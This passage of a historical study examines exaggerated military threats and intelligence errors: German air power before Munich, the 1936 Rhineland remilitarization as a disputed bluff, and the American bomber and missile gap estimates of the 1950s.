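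But Vuillemin had good reason to worry about his own side. That September, a senior French general told the British that French cities had no defense against bombing, which he blamed on years of neglect. The weakness of his own force probably made Vuillemin easier to convince when the Germans exaggerated their strength.

### The British forecasts

British fear of German bombing came mostly from the British themselves. Baldwin told Parliament in 1932, before Hitler came to power, that the bomber would always get through. In 1937 British planners estimated that a 60-day German air offensive would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, according to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950).

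The planners assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people, a rate they took from a small number of German raids during the First World War. At that rate, 600 tons a day for 60 days would produce the 1.8 million casualties in the forecast. Both the casualty rate and the tonnage were far too high. German air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the Second World War, including those killed by flying bombs and rockets.

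In March 1938 the British chiefs of staff warned that Germany might send its whole air force against Britain. Germany had made almost no preparations for such an attack. Most of its aircraft had to support the army against Czechoslovakia, and its fighters could not escort bombers from German bases to London. In August a staff officer in the command responsible for attacking Britain said it could inflict only pinpricks. Late in September its commander, General Hellmuth Felmy, told his superiors that with the forces he had, a war of destruction against England "seemed to be excluded". The following May he still considered the preparations totally inadequate.

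The British did not need German deception to arrive at their forecast, which shows how an exaggeration can succeed even when the rival's intelligence service is reasonably good. British estimates of the number of German aircraft were often closer to the truth than the newspapers' figures. The much larger mistakes were about what those aircraft would do, which nobody could check without a war.

### Munich

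On September 30, 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich that Germany could have the Sudetenland. The Czechs, who had no part in the talks, had to give up their fortified border.

Many people at the time gave the German air force some of the credit for the Munich agreement. In 1939 German air intelligence reported that fear of air attack in London and Paris had contributed directly to the result. German officers had an interest in believing this, but there is also British evidence for it. *The German Air Force*, an independent British estimate from the period, noted that claims of German air superiority had helped shape opinion at the time of the agreement. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet after one of his meetings with Hitler that he had just flown up the Thames and imagined German bombers taking the same course. Londoners were digging trenches in the parks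 and collecting gas masks.

Historians disagree about how much the fear of German bombing affected British policy. Uri Bialer, in *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980), argues that fear of a knockout blow from the air shaped British defense and foreign policy throughout the years before the war. Murray thinks it probably did not decide the British response in 1938. He points out that by September many leading supporters of concessions believed Britain and France could beat Germany, and the military chiefs had become more confident about how a war would end. He thinks the memory of the First World War mattered more. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the cabinet that he could not feel justified in taking a step that would cause "such untold suffering".

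Murray's evidence weakens the idea that the British conceded because they expected to lose. It is weaker evidence that air power was unimportant, because the British expected much of their suffering to come from bombing. In the bargaining model, a state that expects more harm from war will concede more, even if it hasn't changed its mind about who would win. The British forecasts encouraged concessions mainly by raising the harm Britain expected.

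They were still only one influence among several. The chiefs of staff had advised in March that Britain and France could not stop Germany from overrunning western Czechoslovakia. Many Britons thought the Sudeten Germans had a fair claim to join Germany. Chamberlain had wanted a negotiated settlement for months, and he distrusted the Soviet Union, the one other great power that might have helped. For these reasons, he would probably have made large concessions even if he had known the true state of the German air force.

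The air threat also strengthened the case for delay. On September 20 General Hastings Ismay, a senior defense official, advised that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight in six to twelve months, when its air defenses would be stronger. This reason for delay held even if the prediction of 600,000 deaths was wrong.

The effect on France seems to have been greater. Murray describes panic and a collapse in morale. A year earlier, French commanders had boasted that a "forest of guns" would keep German aircraft away from their border defenses. After Vuillemin's visit, the French foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, warned the German ambassador that an attack on Czechoslovakia would mean war, but also begged Germany not to force France to keep its promise. The Germans learned a good deal about French resolve from this. But France was also unwilling to fight without Britain, so it's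 hard to separate Bonnet's fear of bombing from his doubts about his ally.

Murray thinks the true condition of the German air force was one of the reasons Hitler settled for negotiations during the crisis instead of invading. On this reading, Hitler did not think his air force was ready, even though his rivals were afraid of it.

### The price of the bluff

The exaggeration directly damaged the German air force. Göring wanted front-line aircraft he could count and display, and the shortage of spare parts lasted throughout the war. Britain's 1936 expansion plan put more emphasis on reserves. According to Weapons and Warfare, it required reserve aircraft equal to 75 percent of front-line strength for immediate use and another 150 percent for a long war. These reserves would let squadrons keep fighting after heavy losses, though they did little to impress visitors.

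British fear of bombers also led to the defenses that later defeated them. In January 1935 a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard began to look for ways to stop an air attack. British radar began on February 26, when Robert Watson-Watt showed that radio waves reflected from an airplane could reveal its position. Concern about German air power had led to the committee's creation, and it kept the work funded. Hitler's claim of parity came a month after Watson-Watt's demonstration, so it can't have prompted the research. Five radar stations covered the approaches to London at the time of Munich, and about 20 covered the east and south coasts a year later.

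British leaders had at first relied more on bombers than fighters, hoping to deter Germany. At the end of 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, persuaded the cabinet to give fighters more weight. He argued that the air force's first task was to prevent a knockout blow, since Britain could expect to win a long war if it survived the beginning. The Spitfire, one of the two fighters that mattered most in 1940, joined its first squadron in August 1938 (RAF Museum, *British Military Aviation in 1938*), the same month as Vuillemin's tour.

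By the spring of 1939 British factories were producing aircraft almost as fast as German ones. In 1940 Britain built about 15,000 and Germany fewer than 11,000. When the Germans tried to defeat Britain from the air that summer, they had captured bases in France and could send fighters with their bombers, but they still lost to an air defense that had been much weaker in 1938.

Not all of this harm to Germany came from bluffing. Its real air force was large enough by 1938 to make any British government arm, and German crews also used the extra year to finish their training and learn to fly newer planes. But the exaggeration made the threat look greater and nearer than it was, and an opponent that believes it is already behind has more reason to arm quickly.

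Munich also led Hitler and his officers to overestimate what their air force could achieve without fighting. According to Murray's *The Easy War*, German air intelligence cited the panic of the previous autumn when it argued in May 1939 that a war in eastern Europe might well stay local, despite British and French promises. In July, Hitler's own technical staff put on a display for him at the air force's test center at Rechlin. They wanted a larger share of the budget, so they implied that aircraft still in design or testing were almost ready for production. Göring said in 1942 that Hitler had made "the most serious decisions" based on what he saw there.

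On August 26, 1939, Hitler wrote to Mussolini that he was willing to attack Poland even at the risk of trouble with Britain and France. One reason he gave was that Germany undoubtedly had superiority in the air. Germany invaded on September 1, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

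## The Rhineland, March 1936: a move backed by weak forces

On March 7, 1936, a year after he announced his air force, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany bordering France and Belgium. Two treaties barred German forces from it. France had the larger army but did not use it, and many people have since described the march as a successful bluff. It was a bluff only if the Germans would have backed down had the French resisted, and the evidence on this is mixed.

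### Why the zone mattered

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep troops or build fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometers of its eastern bank. Germany accepted these limits again in 1925, in the Treaty of Locarno, which Britain and Italy guaranteed. The last Allied occupation troops left the Rhineland in 1930.

The demilitarized zone meant that a new war with Germany would start on German soil, and it let France threaten Germany. A prosecutor at the Nuremberg trial pointed out that French troops could get well into Germany, even east of the Rhine, before they met any resistance (PHDN, 1945). This mattered a great deal to France's eastern allies, Poland and Czechoslovakia, because the best help France could give them against a German attack was to invade Germany from the west.

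According to *The First Capitulation* (Parker, 1956), once German troops were back in the Rhineland, Germany could assemble an attacking army about 100 miles farther west and defend a line farther forward. The German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, told an American diplomat that Germany would do nothing active abroad until "the Rhineland had been digested". He said that once Germany had built its fortifications, the countries of central Europe would realize that France could no longer enter Germany at will.

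### Hitler's decision

Hitler told his military adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, about the plan on February 12. Two days later he explained his reasoning to Ulrich von Hassell, the German ambassador in Rome. *7. März 1936* (Funke, 1970) draws on Hassell's notes. Hitler had originally thought of acting in the spring of 1937, when Germany would be better armed. But other countries were arming too. Britain was militarily weak and preoccupied with Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, and France had political troubles at home. He expected economic sanctions at most.

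Funke thinks Hitler had good grounds for his view of Britain but little more than belief behind his confidence about France. Hassell advised him to wait. Hitler refused, partly because he feared that the demilitarized zone would become harder to challenge the longer it lasted.

Hitler used a mutual assistance pact between France and the Soviet Union as his pretext, saying it violated Locarno. The French parliament had not yet approved the pact. Hassell had the impression that Hitler wanted parliament to approve it, since he would not try to prevent this by warning Paris and London.

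There may have been room for a deal. In late 1935 the French ambassador in Berlin, André François-Poncet, urged his government to open talks with Germany. He was ready to accept some German garrisons in the zone if Germany solemnly promised not to fortify it, but his government did not take up the idea. Braubach (1956), in *Der Einmarsch deutscher Truppen in die entmilitarisierte Zone am Rhein*, thinks Hitler probably never expected to get what he wanted by negotiating, and so planned early on to present the other powers with a fait accompli.

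### How many troops marched

The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, signed the order on March 2. Hitler chose a Saturday, when ministers in Paris and London would be away for the weekend. Most of the soldiers thought they were on an exercise until that morning. The troops were already moving when Neurath summoned the foreign ambassadors at 10 a.m. and handed them an offer of 25-year nonaggression pacts and a German return to the League of Nations. Funke argues that Hitler included the League to appeal to the British, who would want to discuss the offer before doing anything else.

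Published figures for the force range from about 3,000 to well over 30,000 men, mainly because they measure different things. A 1955 U.S. Naval Institute article gives several of the larger figures.

| Number of men | Who is included |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 | The three battalions that went to Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, near the western border |
| About 30,000 | All the soldiers who moved, according to Braubach |
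| About 35,000 | 19 infantry and 13 artillery battalions, according to the U.S. Naval Institute |
| 65,000 or more | The same battalions plus the state police, whom the army absorbed at once |
| About 100,000 | The whole force a few weeks later, including members of paramilitary organizations |

Even the figure of 35,000 is ambiguous. Watt's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* gives the same total but includes the armed police. Hitler preferred a low number. The Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Rhineland Occupation* quotes him telling dinner guests during the war that he "only had four brigades".

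Unlike Hitler's claim of air parity a year earlier, Germany's official announcement on the day of the march did not exaggerate the size of its force. It listed 19 infantry battalions, 13 artillery detachments and two flights of fighters, most of them to be stationed along the Rhine, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Rhineland Demilitarised Zone*. If the march was a bluff, it misled France about whether Germany would fight, and perhaps about how much strength Germany had in reserve.

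### What the troops would have done

In the familiar account, the German troops had orders to turn back if the French crossed the border. EBSCO's *German Troops March into the Rhineland* gives this version, and Watt wrote in 1956 that all 19 battalions were to withdraw if France acted.

Blomberg's written order is hard to reconcile with the familiar story. He reserved the decision about what to do if the other powers began military preparations, but if they crossed the border with offensive intent, German forces were to follow their existing instructions for deployment and combat. *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* records that Blomberg had been ordering plans for armed resistance to foreign sanctions since October 1933. Watt himself returned to the question in 1966 with a note on the German plans. The case against the familiar story starts from that note and holds that the troops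 were to resist, or at least to fight as they fell back.

The two accounts may be partly about different troops. Braubach, who describes Blomberg's order, also thinks that the three battalions near the border had instructions to avoid combat and march back if the French came. Those battalions could not have held Aachen or Saarbrücken against a French army. Pulling them back toward the main force on the Rhine would have been sensible even if Germany meant to defend the river, and would not have meant giving up the whole zone. Later writers could easily have taken an order to three battalions as an order to all 19.

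The orders to resist do not show that the Germans would have resisted for long. Braubach is confident that they could neither have defended the west bank nor held out for long on the east bank. Hitler could also have changed the orders, and he came close to calling off the operation. On March 5 he heard reports that the Western powers might act and asked Hossbach whether the troops could still be stopped. After the march, Blomberg urged him to offer to withdraw the three forward battalions if France sent an ultimatum. The German military attachés in London then telegraphed that the chances of war were about even, but Hitler ignored their warning.

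Much of the evidence that Hitler would have retreated comes from Hitler himself. He later said that the 48 hours after the march were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that if the French had marched, Germany would have had to withdraw in disgrace. He had a reason to tell the story this way, because the weaker his army had been, the more impressive his nerve looked beside his generals' caution.

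The generals had their own motives for what they said about the Rhineland. Alfred Jodl, a senior staff officer, testified at Nuremberg that the French covering army alone "could have blown us to pieces". He was on trial for planning aggressive war, and Papers Past's *No Guilt Felt* reports that his lawyer used the Rhineland to argue that the generals had thought only of defense. Hermann Göring, however, told interrogators that the army had no orders to withdraw and that Hitler was determined to see the operation through. Göring was still loyal to Hitler's memory and enjoyed contrasting him with the timid generals.

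Evidence from the time confirms that the Germans were nervous. François-Poncet found Hitler unusually restless on March 2, and the American journalist William Shirer saw Blomberg white-faced in the Reichstag on March 7. But this doesn't show what Hitler would have done if France had intervened. Germany would probably have resisted a small French incursion but avoided a full war, and Hitler may not have decided where he would stop. The march was therefore a bluff if we take it as a threat of full-scale war, but probably not if we take it as a threat to fight at all.

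### Why France did not march

The French had warning. In 1935 their consul in Cologne reported preparations for barracks, and in February 1936 the government discussed what to do. The generals said the troops in the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border, were there for defense, so any advance would require calling up reserves. The cabinet decided to tell Britain that France would not tolerate a violation of the demilitarized zone and would respond by going to the League of Nations. The cabinet had largely given up on acting immediately and alone before the Germans moved.

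On the morning of March 7, several civilian ministers, including Georges Mandel, wanted to act at once. General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, discouraged them. He thought France would have the upper hand at first but would lose a long war, because Germany had more men and industry. France's army had about 340,000 men on paper against roughly 300,000 Germans, but it had no substantial mobile force ready to push the Germans out. The smallest step Gamelin offered was the *couverture*, a partial mobilization that would have produced about 750,000 men. The air force and navy said they could not act without general mobilization. Ministers seem to have agreed that this would be an economic disaster.

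French intelligence made the task look harder still by putting German strength in the Rhineland at 265,000, a figure that included the members of every Nazi organization there. Watt puts the true number at about 35,000. In February, before the march, a Belgian newspaper's military expert had already made a similar mistake, claiming that Germany had 250,000 trained men in the zone, 150,000 of them Storm Troopers (*Nazi Threat to European Peace*, Papers Past).

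France also had financial and political reasons not to mobilize. It still kept the franc at a fixed value in gold, so a war scare that made investors sell francs would drain its reserves. Investors saw German remilitarization as a bigger problem for France than for the other countries that had stayed on gold. Schuker (1986), in *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, gave these financial limits much more weight than earlier historians had. France also had a caretaker government, with elections due that spring, and newspapers on both the right and the left opposed action.

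France could not count on Britain. Anthony Eden, by now foreign secretary, insisted that the French consult London before they did anything. According to the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told him that Britain was in no state to fight and could not accept any policy that risked war. In later military staff talks with France, Britain could promise only two divisions within fifteen days of the start of a war.

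British reluctance came from more than weakness. Huang (1973), in *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, traced the government's discussions over the preceding three months and found that one belief, that the Rhineland was German territory, gradually came to dominate them. Lord Lothian, a former minister, told Flandin that the Germans were "only going into their own back garden".

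### Whether better information would have mattered

German History in Documents and Images' *Wehrmacht Units Occupy the Demilitarized Rhineland Zone* lists two reasons why France did not march, its overestimate of the German force and the lack of British support.

A calculation shows when information could have changed France's decision. Suppose France valued getting the zone back at 0.4, and put the harm from mobilizing at 0.1 and the further harm from a war at 0.5. It would gain 0.3 if the Germans withdrew and lose 0.2 if they fought, even if it won. France should march if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 60 percent, so good intelligence could change its decision. But if the harm from mobilizing alone were 0.45, France would lose by marching even if it knew that the Germans would withdraw.

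The air force, the navy and the politicians worried about the election seem to have been closer to the second case. They objected to mobilization itself, so a lower count of German troops would not have answered them. It would not have reassured Gamelin either, because he already expected to win at the start and feared the long war that might follow. A correct figure might have helped Mandel argue for a smaller operation, but the army had no plan for one. On March 11 the war minister, General Louis Maurin, presented a proposal to occupy part of the Saar, but even that opened with the condition that France could act only as part of a League operation.

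Knowing that Hitler would back down would have been much more useful to Gamelin, because it would have removed his main worry. But no spy could have learned this if Hitler had not yet decided.

France's own constraints mostly deterred it, and German deception played a small part. The inflated figure came from French analysts, as it had in 1934, and it suited generals who did not want to advance. Maurin later told a colleague that after spending billions on the Maginot Line, France would be mad to go out in front of it on some adventure.

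### Taking first instead of threatening

Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland without first demanding the right to station them there. This left France to choose between starting the fighting and conceding by doing nothing. If he had instead made the demand and threatened to send troops if France refused, France could have said no, as in the game with one demand, and he would have had to march or back down.

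Delay therefore helped Germany, because each meeting of the French cabinet, the Locarno powers and the League Council gave its troops more time to settle in. On March 19 the Locarno powers agreed to ask Germany to build no fortifications in the zone and to keep no more than 20 battalions and 12 artillery batteries there, about the force it had announced on the first day. Hitler rejected this on March 24. In May the British sent him a questionnaire about his intentions, which he never answered.

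A fait accompli also doesn't require the rival to believe a claim about strength. The troops only have to be numerous enough that removing them would take a real military operation. The U.S. Naval Institute's article judges that Hitler got the size about right: the force was too small to threaten France or Belgium, but too large for them to eject without considerable effort and a risk of war. It also stayed inside Germany, so foreign governments found it easier to treat the march as a breach of a treaty than as an attack. (Since Hitler made no threat beforehand, cases like this one tend to be missing from statistics on whether threats work.)

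France did make threats. Flandin had told everyone who asked that France would resist a German move. On the evening of March 8 the prime minister, Albert Sarraut, declared on the radio that France would not leave Strasbourg under German guns. Two days later Flandin suggested to the other Locarno powers that France might act alone, though the French cabinet had already shown that it would not. The threats frightened Blomberg and the attachés in London, but Hitler held out and called the French bluff, though he may have been bluffing about his own readiness for war.

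### The disputed counterfactual

Historians disagree about what would have happened if France had marched. Parker argues that a large attack by the forces of the *couverture* would probably have succeeded, especially since France could have called on the Polish and Czech armies. Braubach agrees that France and its neighbors could have restored the zone without great sacrifice, and he thinks Britain would have followed if France had acted firmly. Alexis Leger, the senior official in the French foreign ministry, made the same prediction about Britain on March 7, and a Belgian general wrote in his diary that Belgium and Britain would have to follow France in.

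Schuker's article is the best-known challenge to this view. France would have needed time to assemble an army, and German orders make an immediate retreat less likely than in the familiar story. Polish help was doubtful. The Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, promised to honor the alliance, but he made the promise confident that France would not act, and he told his deputy that the alliance did not apply.

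A successful French advance might also have solved little. A long occupation might have met passive resistance, as in the Ruhr, and divided France from Britain again. A German retreat would have embarrassed Hitler without stopping his rearmament. Shirer believed Hitler could not have survived the humiliation, while François-Poncet thought his power was already secure enough to withstand it. Neither could test this. Confident claims that France could have prevented the Second World War in March 1936 depend on Shirer being right or on France being willing to march again later.

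### What success taught Hitler and others

The immediate effects are clearer. In a plebiscite on March 29, almost 99 percent of voters approved of what Hitler had done, according to the official count. The vote was not free, but American observers in Berlin noticed real satisfaction even among Germans who disliked the regime.

Hitler's generals had warned him that the move risked war, but no war followed. Braubach writes that Hitler treated them with growing contempt and mistrust from then on. According to Otto Meissner, one of his senior officials, Hitler said his intuition was a better guide than the calculations of nervous experts. In 1938 General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the army's general staff, warned that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring in France and Britain. Hitler overruled him, and Beck resigned that August, a few weeks before the Munich Agreement.

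Flandin told British friends that France's alliances with Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had become almost worthless, because those countries no longer expected effective French help. This fits Anne Sartori's argument about reputations for honesty. France had said it would resist and had not, so others, including Hitler, had less reason to believe its later promises.

But Hitler read too much into the episode. France had declined to fight over a demilitarized zone on German soil, when Britain was urging restraint and much of the public in both countries thought Germany had a reasonable case. None of these conditions applied to Poland in 1939.

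## The bomber gap and the missile gap: how American estimates went wrong

French and British officials overestimated Germany in the 1930s largely because of their own assumptions. In the 1950s American officials made the same mistake about the Soviet Union, on a larger scale. They first feared a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in aircraft that could reach the United States, and then a "missile gap" in intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs. Neither lead existed. The Soviet government encouraged both mistakes, but most of the exaggeration came from American analysts, generals and politicians.

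The official forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA produced jointly with the State Department and the intelligence staffs of the armed services. For most of the decade the Air Force supplied the figures on Soviet bombers, and the CIA had little authority to question them. Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* traces American exaggeration back to the 1940s, well before the bomber gap.

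### Ten bombers over Moscow

In April 1955, Western observers at rehearsals for Moscow's May Day parade saw as many as ten of a new four-engine jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison, flying in formation. The previous year's parade had included one. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a set of notes for the president's National Security Council, reports that the Air Force had expected the Soviets to have 50 Bisons in service by mid-1957. After the rehearsals, the Air Force reasoned that ten in the air meant at least 17 existed, so production must have begun in August 1954. Assuming that output would rise to 13 a month, it calculated that the Soviets would build 247 by the end of 1957.

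The Soviet government wanted its air display to be noticed. In June, Soviet engineers at a Toronto trade fair told their hosts that the next Moscow display would make American airpower look obsolete. The CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955) interpreted this new interest in publicity partly as "muscle-flexing". At the Aviation Day display in July, American attachés counted ten Bison bombers, then nine, then another nine. The Air Force assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many as these 28.

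In a well-known story, the Soviets fooled the attachés by flying the same aircraft past repeatedly. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that some analysts suggested this years later but nobody has confirmed it. The historian Timothy Naftali told the story as fact at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In Arms Control Wonk's (2012) version, the same ten bombers passed the reviewing stand six times, which would make 60 aircraft and doesn't match the attachés' count. The Soviets may simply have flown every Bison they had.

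Two details offer some circumstantial support for the story, though neither proves it. Groups of ten, nine and nine would fit a single formation passing three times, with one aircraft dropping out after the first pass. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) recorded only ten Bisons two years later.

Even if the story is true, the trick explains little of the bomber gap. If only ten Bisons were in the air, the attachés would have counted 18 too many, and doubling their count would have raised the error to 36, but the forecasts were soon wrong by hundreds. The Air Force had also already reached its figure of 247 in April, based on ten aircraft that really were in the air together.

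### From ten aircraft to seven hundred

By March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, which were turboprop heavy bombers. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. To reach that total, Soviet factories would have had to build about 15 heavy bombers a month for three and a half years. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 that they used as tankers.

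Kaplan explains how analysts arrived at such large numbers. The Soviets built the Bison at the Fili plant in Moscow, where Americans could watch aircraft take off but couldn't go inside. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from wartime German photographs and calculated how many bombers an efficient factory of that size could make. They applied a learning curve, the American manufacturers' rule for how production speeds up with experience. They also assumed that Fili worked two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second plant when the first reached its peak.

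American studies of possible targets suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to destroy everything they presumably wanted to destroy, so analysts found it natural to believe that the Soviets would build roughly that many.

In the foreword to the 1956 estimate, the agencies acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, and that their forecast relied partly on how Soviet leaders might judge their own needs. They wrote that the Soviets could acquire 700 bombers and probably would, but that the agencies could not predict this with confidence. The conclusions, a few paragraphs later, stated without qualification that the Soviets "will have" them.

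The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes the mistake as mirror-imaging. The United States had a large fleet of long-range bombers, so its analysts expected the Soviet Union to want one too, although the Soviets had little experience with long-range bombing. Analysts made a similar mistake about aerial tankers. In 1954, when the Soviet air force had never refueled a plane in flight, the agencies expected it to have as many as 850 tankers by 1959. It eventually acquired about 70.

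CIA economists found the error in the bomber forecasts by studying numbers painted on aircraft. Their official job was to estimate Soviet military spending, which gave them a reason to ask for data on bombers. The Air Force assumed that the Fili plant built Bison bombers in batches of ten. But the economists, under Edward Proctor, found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when the plant had built each aircraft, and the dates left no time for it to have built the missing ones. The plant probably built Bisons in batches of five, so it was making about half as many as the Air Force thought.

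The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew, including the plant's size, the 1955 display and Soviet intentions. Little of this was evidence of how many bombers the plant was actually making. The plant's size set only an upper limit on production, and the claim about Soviet intentions rested on what Americans believed.

Photographs gave the CIA further reason to doubt the Air Force. In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed nine long-range bomber bases. There were no Bisons at any of them. President Dwight Eisenhower could now turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers, but he couldn't tell Congress or the public why, because the flights were secret.

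The head of the Air Force, General Nathan Twining, had toured Soviet air bases and factories that June. Shepley, who covered the trip for Time, concluded that the United States had been overrating Soviet airpower. By 1958 the agencies had dropped the large bomber forecasts.

### How analysts forecast missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Before then, American agencies had forecast that Soviet ICBMs would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was quite accurate. After Sputnik they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959, and by December they thought the Soviets could have 500 missiles by mid-1961.

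Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. This is slightly oversimplified, since the March 1956 forecast was for 700 heavy bombers. But analysts had no solid evidence of missile production to support either number, and they kept their assumption about Soviet aims. They reasoned that if the Soviets weren't building bombers to attack the United States, they must be building missiles to do it.

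Analysts began their forecasts with Soviet flight tests, which they could follow by radar from Turkey and by intercepting the missiles' radio signals. The tests gave them some idea of when the missile would be ready. The American company Convair thought a missile needed at least 20 tests. Analysts then estimated how many missiles the Soviets could produce by measuring factories in U-2 photographs and applying a learning curve.

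The intelligence agencies still had to guess how many factories the Soviets would use and how much they wanted the missiles. In the estimate approved in February 1960, the low forecast assumed one plant and the high forecast two, giving a range of 350 to 450 missiles on launchers in mid-1963. General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, forecast 640. He had much the same evidence as everyone else, but he believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, not just enough missiles to deter an attack.

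The table shows how the forecasts for mid-1961 changed. The 1957 figure comes from Garthoff and the others from Bird and Bird. The last estimate describes the force in September 1961.

| Date of estimate | CIA or agreed figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Up to 500 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | About 50 |
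| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented | 10–25 |
| **Actually deployed** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

Forecasts for later years were also too high. In August 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 400 ICBMs by mid-1963, the Air Force expected 700, and the Army and Navy expected 200, but the actual number was 91.

### The missiles nobody could find

Analysts began to doubt the forecasts when they saw how few missiles the Soviets were testing. By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs, and a long pause followed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy came to believe that the missile had problems. The Air Force thought the pause meant that the missile had no problems and that the Soviets were already deploying it.

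In August 1959 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft found that the Soviet Union had conducted 15 missile tests since the previous November, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had forecast. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, which contradicted the earlier belief in a crash program.

The CIA also looked for signs of construction. Roland Inlow, one of its missile analysts, used what American contractors knew about building missile bases to estimate that a force of 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen construction on that scale. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites, so a group from several agencies examined about 95 locations in 1960. It could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

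Some intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, still weren't convinced. They claimed in briefings that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If that was true, searches could have failed because the missiles were well hidden.

The U-2 couldn't settle the dispute because it had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose route included a suspected missile site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and the overflights ended.

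Corona, the first American photographic satellite program, covered much more territory than the U-2. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but over the following year they showed that many suspected sites were not missile bases or were still in early construction.

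In the spring of 1961 the CIA also heard from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the United States and Britain. He called the missile gap a hoax. Analysts now understood that the Soviets had tested the SS-6 missile without deploying it widely because their leaders had decided to wait for a better model. The SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities, and could not stay fueled for long.

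On September 21, 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even the lower figure was more than twice the actual number. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that a satellite mission late that year provided the first definitive proof, ruling out a large force hidden in Siberia.

### Who gained from the gaps

The Air Force had a strong interest in high forecasts, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so low forecasts suited them. Their low forecasts turned out to be the most accurate, but the other agencies had reasons besides the competition for money to distrust them. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

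Companies also had a stake in the estimates. Convair made the Atlas, the first American ICBM, and in the summer of 1958 one of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. An investigation found no missing tests, and Lanphier's sources had probably counted shorter-range missiles by mistake. But he was right that the Soviets could hardly have hundreds of ICBMs ready within two or three years if they had tested only six. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but the agency slowly came to accept that the Soviets would have fewer missiles than it had forecast.

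People with no obvious financial interest also raised the alarm. Eisenhower had asked a panel to study early warning and the protection of civilians. The panel's secret Gaither Report reached him in November 1957 and soon leaked to the press. It warned that a surprise missile attack might destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Researchers at RAND, an institute that worked for the Air Force, had the same fear. They checked whether their conclusions still held if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. But from 1959 they received only the Air Force's forecasts, and didn't know that some agencies expected as few as 50.

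Democrats used the missile gap against Eisenhower's Republican administration. In October 1960 their presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy, said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Noon* (2012) claims that Kennedy knew all along that this was wrong, but the evidence is thin. CIA director Allen Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on July 23, as Day shows. But in an estimate a few days later, the CIA still forecast a large Soviet force, and when Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Kennedy could have learned that the gap was in dispute, but nobody could yet prove to him that it didn't exist.

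Part of the public argument rested on an unfair comparison. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that people compared the missiles the Soviets could build with those the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new figures showed what the Soviets probably would build. This was a better measure, but it looked suspicious because it also made the threat look smaller. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the measure had changed.

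Eisenhower was skeptical partly because he had learned from the bomber gap. When the new charges began to spread in 1958, he had an aide find out why the predicted bombers had never appeared. The aide reported that the forecasts had assumed a second factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower could not share the U-2 photographs with his critics, so his assurances sounded complacent.

### How much the Soviets contributed

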